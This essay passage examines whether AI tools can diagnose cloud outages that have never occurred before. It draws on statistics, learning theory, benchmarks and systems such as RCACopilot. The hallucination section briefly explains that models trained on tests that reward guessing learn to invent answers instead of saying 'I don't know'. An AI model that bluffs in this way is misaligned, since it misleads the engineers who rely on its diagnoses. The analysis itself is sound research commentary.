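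Even if incidents were independent, the system stable and the categories perfect, no method could reliably estimate the missing mass in relative terms for every possible mix of kinds, as Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. Rajaraman and colleagues show that getting within three percentage points of 15% is feasible. But when the missing mass is tiny, an estimate can be very close in percentage points and still be wrong by a large factor.

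The proof compares two worlds that can produce the same record. Two rare kinds of failure, A and B, have a small combined probability p. In the first world A has a quarter of p and B has three quarters, and in the second world these shares are swapped. In both worlds, the kinds rarer than A and B also have a combined probability of p. Suppose the record contains A and everything more common, but not B or anything rarer. The missing mass is then 1.75p in the first world and 1.25p in the second, a ratio of 7 to 5. Any method must give the same answer in both worlds because it works from the same record. Mossel and Ohannessian construct a mix of kinds in which this difficulty recurs as the record gets longer.

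They also discuss an exception, heavy-tailed distributions, in which probabilities fall off so slowly that the many rare kinds together have substantial weight. For these, the Good-Turing estimate is accurate in relative terms. Microsoft's incidents may well follow such a distribution, with 163 categories overall and one appearing 27 times, but a year of data can't establish how the probabilities of the rarest kinds fall off.

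### Rare failures and large losses

The missing mass counts a brief glitch the same as an outage that closes airports. Suppose that 652 of Microsoft's incidents had cost $10,000 each and that one, of a new kind, had cost $20 million. New kinds would make up 25% of the incidents but about 82% of the losses. A tool that diagnosed every repeat and no new failure would be right 75% of the time, but the incidents it diagnosed would account for only 18% of the losses.

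These costs are invented, but real losses can be extremely uneven. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that the outages of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, caused at least $10 billion in damage worldwide. If a $10 billion loss has a yearly chance of one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Raising the chance to two in 10,000 adds another $1 million a year, though the change in probability is far too small for any incident record to detect.

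However, an expensive failure need not be new. Faulty updates had broken computers long before 2024, and this one was exceptional for the number of machines it reached at once. Microsoft's engineers rated the new attack above the port failure, but that is a single comparison. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose weighting defects by severity as a future refinement. For incidents, this could mean dividing the cost of the singletons by the cost of all incidents. But in the example above, the result would be at most 25% in a year without the $20 million outage and could be as high as 82% in a year with it, so the estimate would depend mostly on whether the rare event had happened yet.

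Safety engineers have known for decades how little a clean record shows about rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability, and who assumes a constant failure rate, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

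*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The most commonly quoted standard for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A test would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds of another billion. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that has gone five years without losing a whole region has an even chance of going another five.

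Designers start with some evidence about a system's reliability, because they know how they built it and may have built similar ones before. Littlewood and Strigini examine this kind of evidence, including mathematical proofs and the use of several independently written versions of a program, and find that it helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, the expected chance of success in the next is 11/12, or about 92%, and even that assumes the next project resembles the others. A diagnostic tool that had solved its first ten new failures would warrant roughly the same confidence.

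Testing and fixing for longer gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so engineers remove those early and are left with ever rarer ones. In one command and control system, testers had to run the program almost 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

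A fault like that hardly matters on a single computer, but on 100,000 machines running the same program it would appear about every 18 days. Large cloud companies therefore see failures that no reasonable amount of testing would have found. If the code contains enough such faults, some of each month's incidents will be the first of their kind.

### The value of handling repeats

Competence on past failures still matters. Three out of four of Microsoft's incidents that year repeated a category already in the record. If a tool had saved an engineer one hour on each of these 490 incidents, engineers could have spent some of that time on the new failures. That is a strong practical reason to use such a tool, even if the weak form of the claim is true.

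The speed of the repeats also helps, provided the tool learns quickly. Suppose a failure first appears on 1 February and returns on the 5th and the 10th. Only the first incident is new to a retrieval system that receives each postmortem within a day or two, but all three are new to a model whose training ended in January and which has no access to later records. For that model, the share of new incidents could be well above 25%, because repeats of any failure that first appeared after its training would also count as new. A company might gain more from adding yesterday's postmortem promptly than from adding another five years of old ones.

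Cheaper tools also work best on repeated failures. Once engineers know that a server has run out of ports, they can write a script that restarts the process responsible, or change the code to prevent the problem. An AI system should therefore be compared with a good script or a permanent fix, which may be faster and more reliable for the failure that happened 27 times. But few teams have time to write and maintain scripts for 163 categories, especially when many of them have appeared only two or three times. An AI system that can use a single postmortem, without anyone writing a script, would be most useful for those rare categories.

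## What learning theory says about unfamiliar failures

An AI system learns to diagnose incidents from past ones, which are never exactly like the new ones it will face. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, has several results about this. Most of them rest on assumptions that a modern diagnostic system may not satisfy, so even those that seem to prove the strong form of the claim, that the record limits what a system can diagnose, may not apply. Much also depends on what has changed since training.

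### Four kinds of change

Suppose an online shop's diagnostic system learned from a year of incidents, and a software update then changes the wording of disk errors from "no space left" to "volume quota exceeded". Disks still fill up as often, and the repair is the same. Only the inputs look different, which researchers call covariate shift. A system that relied on the old wording will miss the failure, while one that relied on the disk's usage figure will still work.

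The frequencies of causes can change too. Suppose the database caused 80 of last year's 100 slow checkouts and the network caused 20. Engineers repair the database's main weakness, and the following year the database causes only 5 slow checkouts while the network causes 20 again. Each cause produces the same symptoms as before, but the network now causes 80% of slow checkouts. A system that always answers "database" drops from 80% accuracy to 20%. If the company knows the new frequencies, it can correct for this by adjusting the odds the system gives each cause.

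The problem is worse when a symptom changes its meaning. For years, "connection refused" meant that a server had crashed. Then the shop installed a proxy, a go-between for network traffic, which sends the same message when it turns away excess requests. A system trained on the old records will misdiagnose these refusals as crashes, and more training on those records will reinforce the mistake.

Lastly, a failure may have a cause that isn't in the record at all, like the PowerShell attack on Microsoft's email service. A classifier, a program that picks its answer from a fixed list of causes, is always wrong when the true cause isn't on its list, so in the earlier notation *N*, the accuracy on unrecorded kinds, is zero. It may also give a wrong answer a high probability. The probabilities it gives the listed causes typically have to add up to 100%, so an attack that resembles a familiar memory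 fault could lead it to give that fault 97%.

This argument fails once the list includes "none of these". The classifier can then correctly label an attack as new, although it still hasn't found the cause. The argument also doesn't apply to a language model that writes its diagnosis in its own words. For example, Chen and colleagues' tool wrote "I/O Bottleneck" for a kind of failure that wasn't in its store of incidents. The strong form is therefore true by construction for a fixed list of causes, but it needs a separate argument for any other system.

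### A cap on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a general limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data. They call the data it learned from the source and the data it meets in use the target. Their theorem covers rules that answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is a full disk the cause?" For any rule *h* that the learner could have chosen,

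εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

Here εₜ(*h*) is the rule's error rate on the target and εₛ(*h*) its error rate on the source, which ordinary training tries to make small.

The middle term, ½*d*, measures how different the past and future incidents are, ignoring their causes. Any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree about some fraction of past incidents and some fraction of future ones, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. A change in the incidents that doesn't affect any rule's answers therefore adds nothing to the cap.

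The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error rate and target error rate that any single rule achieves. If "connection refused" has changed its meaning and nothing else in the telemetry reveals the change, every rule that is good on old incidents is bad on new ones, so λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, nobody can hope to find a good rule for the target by training only on the source.

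The proof takes three steps. The rule's error on future incidents is at most the best joint rule's error on them plus how often the two rules disagree about them. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on past incidents plus ½*d*. Two rules can only disagree about a past incident if one of them is wrong about it, so their past disagreement is at most the sum of their past errors. Adding these up gives the bound. If a rule is wrong about 10% of past incidents, the largest gap (½*d*) is 15 percentage points and λ is 5%, the rule will be wrong about at most 30% of future incidents.

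The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error can be low even when the bound is high. Suppose all of last year's incidents happened on mail servers and all of next year's will happen on web servers. The learner could choose between two rules. One identifies the disk as the cause whenever the disk is full. The other does the same on mail servers, but on web servers it identifies the disk as the cause whenever the disk isn't full. The rules agree on every past incident but disagree on every future one, so ½*d* is 100 percentage points. If the first rule is always right, λ is zero and the bound is 100% for both rules, even though the first will make no errors and the second will be wrong every time.

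A large divergence removes the company's guarantee but doesn't prove that its tool will fail. Engineers can measure the divergence in advance, using telemetry without any diagnoses. Roughly speaking, they can train a second classifier to tell this month's telemetry from last year's, and the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. They can't measure λ this way, because it depends on the causes of incidents that nobody has diagnosed yet.

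### When the past fits two futures

In the server example, both rules fit every past incident, so more incidents from mail servers would never help a learner choose between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, turns this kind of example into an impossibility result. It describes two possible targets with identical source data that require different answers in some cases. No learner with only the source data can guarantee a low error on both.

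Suppose the right answers differ between two possible futures for 20% of incidents. Any answer a system gives for one of these incidents is wrong in at least one of the futures. Its error rates in the two futures therefore add up to at least 20%, so in at least one of them it must be wrong at least 10% of the time.

Looking at the new telemetry doesn't always help. One popular method, reweighting, gives more influence to the past incidents that most resemble the new ones. If web servers supplied 1% of past incidents and will supply half of future ones, each past web server incident counts about 50 times as much. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks are indistinguishable from the training data. The assumptions it examines include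 a small distance between the past and future inputs and the existence of one rule that does well on both. The second assumption isn't enough by itself. In the server example, the sensible rule is perfect in both years, but the old incidents contain no evidence that favors it.

Reweighting also requires the source to cover the target, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out. If no past incident happened on a web server, the records contain no web server incidents to give more weight.

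Translating old and new telemetry into a common description, so that they look alike, does not guarantee that a classifier trained on the old telemetry will work on the new. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the descriptions match and the error on the source is small, but the classifier still fails on the target. Something similar could happen if engineers replaced response times with "slow for this service" and "fast for this service". In the old service, a lost cache made responses slow and a wrong setting made them fail fast, but in the new one a lost cache makes requests fail at once and a wrong setting leaves them waiting. The two services could look identical after the translation, and a classifier that was perfect on the old one would be wrong every time on the new one.

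Learning may require a great deal of data even under favourable assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the source and target are closely related and that a simple rule makes no errors on the target. They find that the number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but that most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target. This helps a cloud company, because a running system produces unlabelled telemetry all day, while an engineer has to spend time diagnosing a failure to label it.

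All these results concern guarantees for a learner that has no other reason to prefer one future to another. An engineer who knows how disks work has a reason to reject the absurd rule, because a machine's name has no effect on what a full disk does. A language model that has learned from manuals and source code may have the same advantage. Defenders of the strong form must therefore also assume that nothing in the model's training favours the right answer.

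### Facts that appear only once

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". A theorem connects the rate of hallucinations to singletons, which the previous section used to estimate how often the next failure is of a new kind. The theorem does not prove that a model must invent causes for failures outside its record.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. The paper assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that it gives statements as much probability as they have in ordinary text. Suppose half of the lunches in the training data appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about half of all new posts about lunch will then report one that is not in the training data. A calibrated model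 has to give about half of its probability to such unrecorded lunches. But the data give no way to tell which of them took place, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

In its simplest version, their bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *m* is the share of the *n* training facts that appear exactly once, *F* is the number of true facts of this type, and *H* is the number of similar falsehoods. With a million facts, the last term is less than one percentage point. With 653, the number of incidents in Microsoft's record, it is 27 points. If 15% of those incidents were singletons, as in the earlier hypothetical, the bound would be below zero and therefore uninformative.

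*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The paper also uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the model can classify dates no better than a coin toss, so nearly every date it generates will be false. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

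These theorems don't cover causes that somebody can work out. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, and write that there is "no statistical reason" for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts. Their proof assumes that unrecorded statements are about equally likely to be true. That seems right for statements about what someone ate for lunch, but usually not for the causes of an outage. When writes are failing and the disk is at 100%, "the disk is full" is far more likely than "someone cut a cable", even if the record contains neither.

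Diagnosing a failure also differs from recalling a fact because the model can have much of the evidence in front of it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a checker could compare its answer with the document and filter out mistakes. A model given the telemetry with the question is in a similar position if the telemetry contains the answer. If a restart has wiped the memory that would have shown the cause, several explanations may fit equally well, and choosing one becomes more like guessing someone's birthday.

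Most diagnoses mix facts a model can infer with facts it has to look up or invent. A model could infer that "the disk filled up because log rotation stopped", but not that this happened "after Tuesday's change by the storage team, as in incident 4127", so even a correct diagnosis may include a false history. Models may also invent causes because of how they are tested. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on them learns to guess. Marking tests differently could change this, which suggests that the guessing doesn't follow from the limits of the record.

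### Recombining known mechanisms

Microsoft's 163 categories form 13,203 possible pairs and 708,561 possible groups of three. Most of these could never cause a failure together, but even the plausible ones far outnumber the 653 recorded incidents. Incident records will never include an example of every combination, but a system that had learned how each mechanism works could, in principle, handle combinations missing from those records.

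A retry storm that starts with a full disk could combine steps that were each recorded in a different postmortem. To diagnose it, a system has to trace the steps backwards, from the traffic to the retries and from the retries to whatever made the first requests fail. It can't do this if it learned only which symptoms go with which labels.

Mistakes are also more likely in long chains. If a system gets each link right 90% of the time, it gets all four links in a chain right only 66% of the time. And mechanisms can together have effects that none has alone, as Facebook's engineers found with their overloaded cables. Someone who knew each part well would still have had to work out how they interacted.

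Theory alone can't establish how often real models handle unfamiliar failures. Games with hidden rules are a convenient test because a designer can combine rules in ways no model has seen. One example is Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this if the newer model had practised on familiar types of puzzle and gained little general skill.

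The poor result also comes from only one game. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind a rival benchmark, replied that it might be an isolated setback. He said Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few of his own games, but Opus 5 did much better overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones than on Kamradt's test. The evidence supports the weak form of the claim more than the strong one, since Opus 5 did improve on unfamiliar games as a whole.

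### Unfamiliar games and open conjectures

Kamradt's test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its inputs and memory. With the same kind of help, it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much like a runbook, the strategies in that harness were useless for a problem their authors hadn't foreseen.

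Results had changed by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it chooses which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With that second harness and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

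The difference between the two scores suggests that some earlier failures had more to do with memory than with novelty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar claim about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize later measured the same kind of gain with Astra.

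Astra's way of playing also looks like recombination. It played a maze game with guards in a different harness, which let it write programs. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat, one for the guards' patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. An engineer facing a new combination of faults might well work the same way.

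It is debatable how new these games were. Their designers limit them to basic ideas that people bring to any puzzle, and the format had been public for months, so companies could have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, though it has no evidence that Anthropic trained on the exact tasks. Success on these games is strong evidence that models can handle new combinations within a known type of problem, but weaker evidence that they can handle new mechanisms.

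Open problems in mathematics protect better against memorised answers, because nobody has written the answers down. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture, Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

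With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more problems. One concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. For example, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different totals, counting zero for an empty selection. The largest of the first *n* powers of two is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this 95 years later by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes for large enough sets.

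A lucky guess can't pass a proof checker, so these results contradict the plainest reading of the strong form, at least in mathematics. The models can't have remembered the solutions either. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the training data for every model Epoch had tested ended no later than June, before any of the solutions existed.

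The low score fits the weak form equally well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, and 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. It also doesn't measure how much was new in the successful proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old work, and that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas. The second observation is encouraging for incident diagnosis, because many unfamiliar failures are also new combinations of known parts.

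### Why an outage is harder to practise on

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees the result of each move at once. Wrong moves lower the score, since a model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets only 1% of the credit for that level, but they do no lasting harm. In an outage, an engineer who restarts the wrong service may destroy the evidence or make the failure spread. The games also behave the same way every time, whereas a fault in a live service may appear once, vanish, and return a week later. ARC Prize stresses this consistency when it warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

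In mathematics, the great advantage is having a checker for proofs. Astra proved one of the conjectures in only one of three attempts. If a system has a one-in-three chance of success on each independent attempt, it has about a 70% chance of finding a correct answer in three attempts when a perfect checker rejects the wrong ones. When diagnosing a failure without a checker, the same system may produce three different diagnoses and have no sure way to choose between them. Even a repair that works may not confirm the diagnosis, since a restart can temporarily fix many different faults.

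First Proof (2026), a test that uses research problems in mathematics, is slightly more like an outage because it deducts marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to give no answer instead. In October, Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, and the best system, which was built on Astra, answered nine. But the organisers knew that each problem had a solution of at most 12 pages, and every system had 24 hours. An on-call engineer has no assurance that a short solution exists and wants an answer within minutes.

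Some diagnoses are nearly as easy to check as a proof. Anyone can see in seconds whether a disk is full, even if full disks have never caused this kind of outage before. But it may take weeks to confirm that two services interfere with each other only under a rare pattern of traffic. If the results from games and mathematics carry over at all, models should do best on new failures whose causes are easy to test, and whether the mechanism is new may matter less than how much effort a wrong guess wastes.

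## How AI systems diagnose incidents from past ones

RCACopilot, which Chen and colleagues built for Microsoft's email service, dates from 2024, and newer systems work differently. It is still worth following step by step because its designers published nearly every part of it, including the formula used to select which past incidents the model reads.

### From alert to diagnosis

A diagnosis starts with an alert. Engineers build a handler in advance for each type of alert. A handler is a small program that works like a flow chart. The handler for messages stuck in the delivery queue first checks a database of known issues. If the alert matches one, the handler suggests the repair. If not, it runs a script that groups the parts of the program waiting at the same point in the code, then finds the most common error message to determine which team to call. A handler can also narrow the search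 from a group of servers to a single machine, or widen it.

In the port failure, the error log contained little more than "No such host is known", which could have many causes. The socket counts showed the cause, but the tool had them only because someone had earlier decided that this handler should collect them.

The handler's output can exceed 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so a model condenses it to 120–140 words. For the port failure, the summary included the total number of sockets and the process using most of them. It said the problem seemed related to the mail connection and needed more investigation, but did not conclude that the ports had run out.

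Next, the tool looks for similar past incidents. FastText, a small program trained on the service's own past incidents, turns the full diagnostic text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that similar texts end up close together. The search picks five past incidents, each from a different category, and GPT-4 receives their summaries and categories along with the new incident's summary. GPT-4 must choose the past incident most likely to have the same root cause, or "Unseen incident", and explain its choice. For an unseen incident, it can create a new category.

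### Why recent incidents dominate

The search ranks past incidents by

similarity = 1/(1 + *d*) × e^(−α*t*),

where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings and *t* is the time between the two incidents. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.3. They calculate *t* from the incidents' dates, so the unit is presumably days. An incident from yesterday then keeps 74% of its weight, one from last week 12%, and one from 20 days ago about 0.25%.

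At these rates, recency easily outweighs resemblance. If an incident from 20 days ago has exactly the same text as the new one, so that *d* is zero, an incident from yesterday will still rank higher unless its *d* is more than about 298.

This suits a service whose failures come in bursts. At Microsoft, one category of failure, in which a customer's invalid setting left messages stuck in a queue, occurred 11 times in 15 days. Another, a network problem, occurred 22 times within a week. A day or two into such a burst, the five very likely include the right category, and the model only has to recognise it.

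The disadvantage is that a failure last seen in April has practically no chance of making the shortlist in October, even if its postmortem is excellent, so the tool handles it as if it were new. This mattered little at Microsoft, where only about 6% of recurring incidents came back after more than 20 days, but a company whose worst failures come once a year would need a much smaller α. This limit comes from the search formula, not the record, so engineers can remove it by changing α.

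### What the scores can and can't show

RCACopilot scored 0.766 on micro-F1 and 0.533 on macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low. For the label "full disk", precision is the share of incidents given that label that really were full disks, and recall is the share of full disks that got the label. Micro-F1 pools all the incidents, and when every incident gets exactly one label, it equals the share of incidents labeled correctly. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual categories, so a category with one incident counts as much as a category with twenty.

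Suppose a test has 20 port failures and five other incidents, each the only one of its kind. A system labels all the port failures correctly, gets one of the other five right and mislabels the other four as port failures. Its micro-F1 is 21/25, or 0.84. Its F1 is about 0.91 for port failures, 1 for the rare category it got right and 0 for the other four, so its macro-F1 is 0.32.

The gap between RCACopilot's two scores therefore suggests that it did worse on rare categories, as expected if the weak form of the claim is true. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test had only about 160 incidents. A category with a single test case usually scores either 0 or 1, so a handful of incidents could change the average substantially. A rare category also isn't necessarily new, since the tool may have had one or two earlier examples of it.

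The total score also doesn't show how well the tool diagnosed new kinds of failure. If 15% of the test incidents were of a new kind, a system that got 90% of the familiar ones and none of the new ones right would score 76.5%. A system that got 80% of the familiar ones and 57% of the new ones right would score almost the same. The first result fits the strong form of the claim, but the second contradicts it. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for familiar and new incidents, so readers can't tell which pattern their tool follows.

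When GPT-4 had to name an incident's category without any past cases, it scored 0.026. That score is weak evidence that the model can't diagnose incidents without a record, because the team had invented the labels. For example, the team used "DispatcherTaskCancelled" for a network problem that made the authentication service unreachable. A model that worked out exactly what had happened could hardly have guessed that name. A fairer test would have given GPT-4 the list of labels with a short description of each, but no past cases.

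Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the score only from 0.766 to 0.761. Keeping GPT-4 but replacing FastText with a general-purpose embedding lowered it to 0.257. Changing the embedding may have upset the balance between text and time that the researchers had tuned for FastText. Even so, the result depended far more on which past cases the model received than on how capable the model was, which makes it a nearly pure example of retrospective competence.

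The 0.766 may also be too high. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they split the incidents by date or at random. Their formula ignores the direction of the time gap, so after a random split the search could have matched test incidents with later ones. They also seem to have chosen α and the number of examples by comparing results on the same test incidents. And they didn't test the method of repeating the last incident's category, which is the obvious simple method for a service with bursts.

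### The full disk

The best evidence that RCACopilot could handle failures absent from its record is a full-disk failure that it labelled "I/O Bottleneck" (I/O, or input/output, means reading and writing data). Its explanation cited errors in important functions that read and write data, including one from the module that writes diagnostic logs, and crashes on several machines. From these it inferred that the system was having difficulty handling the flow of data.

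That is a sensible reading of the errors, but it describes the symptoms more than the cause. An engineer who thought there was a bottleneck might reduce the load or move the data to faster disks, when the fix for a full disk is to delete files. The explanation doesn't mention free space, which would have shown that the disk was full. If the handler never measured it, the problem was missing evidence rather than the model's reasoning.

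Chen and colleagues picked this example and don't report how many other unseen incidents the tool attempted, so this one case can't show how often the tool's new labels were right. They also don't say whether "I/O Bottleneck" counted as correct in the F1 scores.

### Where a new failure breaks the chain

This design can break down at several points when a failure is new. If no monitor detects the failure, the diagnosis never starts. If a monitor detects it but the alert has no handler, the tool has no evidence to work with.

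A handler may not collect the right evidence for a new failure. Alert types describe symptoms, so a new failure with a familiar symptom triggers an existing handler, which collects whatever was useful for the old failures. RCACopilot can add some general checks for new incidents, such as what each part of a program is waiting for. But the attack on Microsoft's email service came in through PowerShell, and a handler written for ordinary crashes might never check the commands that people had sent from outside. A model summarizing the evidence in 140 words may well also leave out the one line that doesn't fit the rest.

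The search for precedents always returns the most similar past cases, even if they barely resemble the new incident. When the record contains nothing relevant, the model has to choose "Unseen incident" to avoid a diagnosis based on irrelevant cases.

The worst case is a neighbour with similar symptoms but a different cause. Microsoft's invalid setting and its network problem both left messages waiting in submission queues for a long time. Suppose the network problem had first appeared the day after the run of 11 invalid settings. The search would have found a case from the day before with almost the same symptom, and the model could have explained convincingly that another customer had entered a bad value. The engineers would have searched through customer settings while the authentication service remained unreachable. If the search had found no neighbour, they would have been no worse off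 than without the tool, but a misleading one would have wasted their time. A longer record doesn't necessarily help, because it also contains more old cases that happen to look like the new one.

### Training on incident text

Before RCACopilot, Microsoft researchers had tried training the model itself on past incidents. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 35,820 past root causes. The models received only the title and summary available when an incident was opened, and had to generate the cause as free text. The researchers trained them on earlier incidents and tested them on later ones.

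The study compared GPT models with RoBERTa and CodeBERT, two much smaller language models. On BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the engineer's own account, RoBERTa scored 4.21 and the best GPT model 4.24, so the two looked about equally good. But RoBERTa produced only 160 different answers for 2,621 incidents. Generic sentences such as "There is a bug in the code" share a few words with many real explanations but are useless to an engineer.

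In interviews about 25 recent incidents, the engineers who had handled them rated the correctness of the root causes suggested by each model. RoBERTa's suggestions averaged 1.56 out of 5, and those of the best GPT model averaged 2.88. The comparison favors the GPT models, because the engineers first picked the best of five suggestions from each, while RoBERTa offered only one. One engineer was impressed that a model had found a very hard-to-detect cause that the team had found only while writing the postmortem. Others worried that the models would do badly on rare incidents, or that a wrong suggestion might prolong an investigation.

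Ahmed and colleagues compared incidents detected by a monitor with incidents reported by people, but they didn't score new kinds of failure separately. The best model's suggested repairs overlapped with the engineers' own 9% to 23% more, depending on the measure, when a monitor had detected the incident. They attribute this to the regular patterns that machine-detected incidents tend to follow. This mildly supports the weak form, though a measure isn't very reliable if RoBERTa could do well on it by repeating itself.

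Their choice of data may also have made the task easier. They dropped about a quarter of the root-cause descriptions, those longer than 100 tokens, because long explanations were hard for both the models and the human judges. A complicated failure that nobody had seen before seems more likely than a routine one to need a long explanation.

When Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their own incidents, it scored 0.103, compared with RCACopilot's 0.766. They had only about 490 training incidents for up to 163 categories, while Ahmed and colleagues had 35,820 incidents, so the low score doesn't show that fine-tuning is a bad method. But the comparison shows that retrieval can use a category with one or two recorded cases, which is too few to train on. Preparing RCACopilot's search also took about 11 seconds, while fine-tuning took 53 minutes.

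### Retrieval when failures recur, and when they don't

Researchers soon applied retrieval to larger collections of incidents. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) describes a study of over 100,000 incidents from more than 1,000 cloud services. Its method puts relevant past incidents into GPT-4's prompt, partly because fine-tuning such a large model was too expensive or impossible.

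Wang and Birman (2025), in *Diagnosing and Resolving Cloud Platform Instability with Multi-modal RAG LLMs*, present ARCA, a system explicitly meant for recurrent incidents. It compares performance measurements as well as text. For each of seven measurements, such as memory use and network traffic, it records the average, variation and rate of change. These 21 numbers let it match incidents that occurred on different hardware or that two people described in different words. Such a search might connect a "death spiral" with "persistent congestion" when a comparison of the wording would not.

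ARCA also retrieves hundreds of similar cases, compared with RCACopilot's five, to place the incident in a broad family and alert every team that might know something about it. This could help with new combinations of problems. When Wang and Birman plotted the embeddings of their incidents, those with both a processor problem and a memory problem fell between the processor and memory clusters, so a wide search should find precedents for both. A retry storm that began with a full disk would be harder to place, because its symptoms don't simply combine two familiar sets.

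ARCA sent incidents to the right team 92% of the time and found the correct repair plan 72% of the time. But the 800 test reports came from a controlled environment, and only three problems caused all of the incidents: computations that ran too long, memory leaks and network delays. In a test like that, nearly every incident closely resembles one already on record.

The results are much weaker when the incidents have less in common. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed duplicate reports of the same incident. They gave models each incident's title and summary and asked for the root cause. In their results for GPT-4.1 on three of the providers, adding the five most similar past reports raised the similarity in meaning between its answers and the official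 causes by at most about one point out of 100. On two of the three, the overlap in wording fell to zero.

Retrieval raised RCACopilot's score from almost nothing to 0.766, a striking contrast with GPT-4.1. This is partly because choosing a label from a list is easier than writing an explanation, and partly because RCACopilot had error logs and socket counts, while GPT-4.1 had a few sentences written for customers. Past incidents also help only if the failure has happened before. At Microsoft, stuck queues kept coming back within days, but the collection of public reports, from which the researchers removed duplicates, contains few such repeats.

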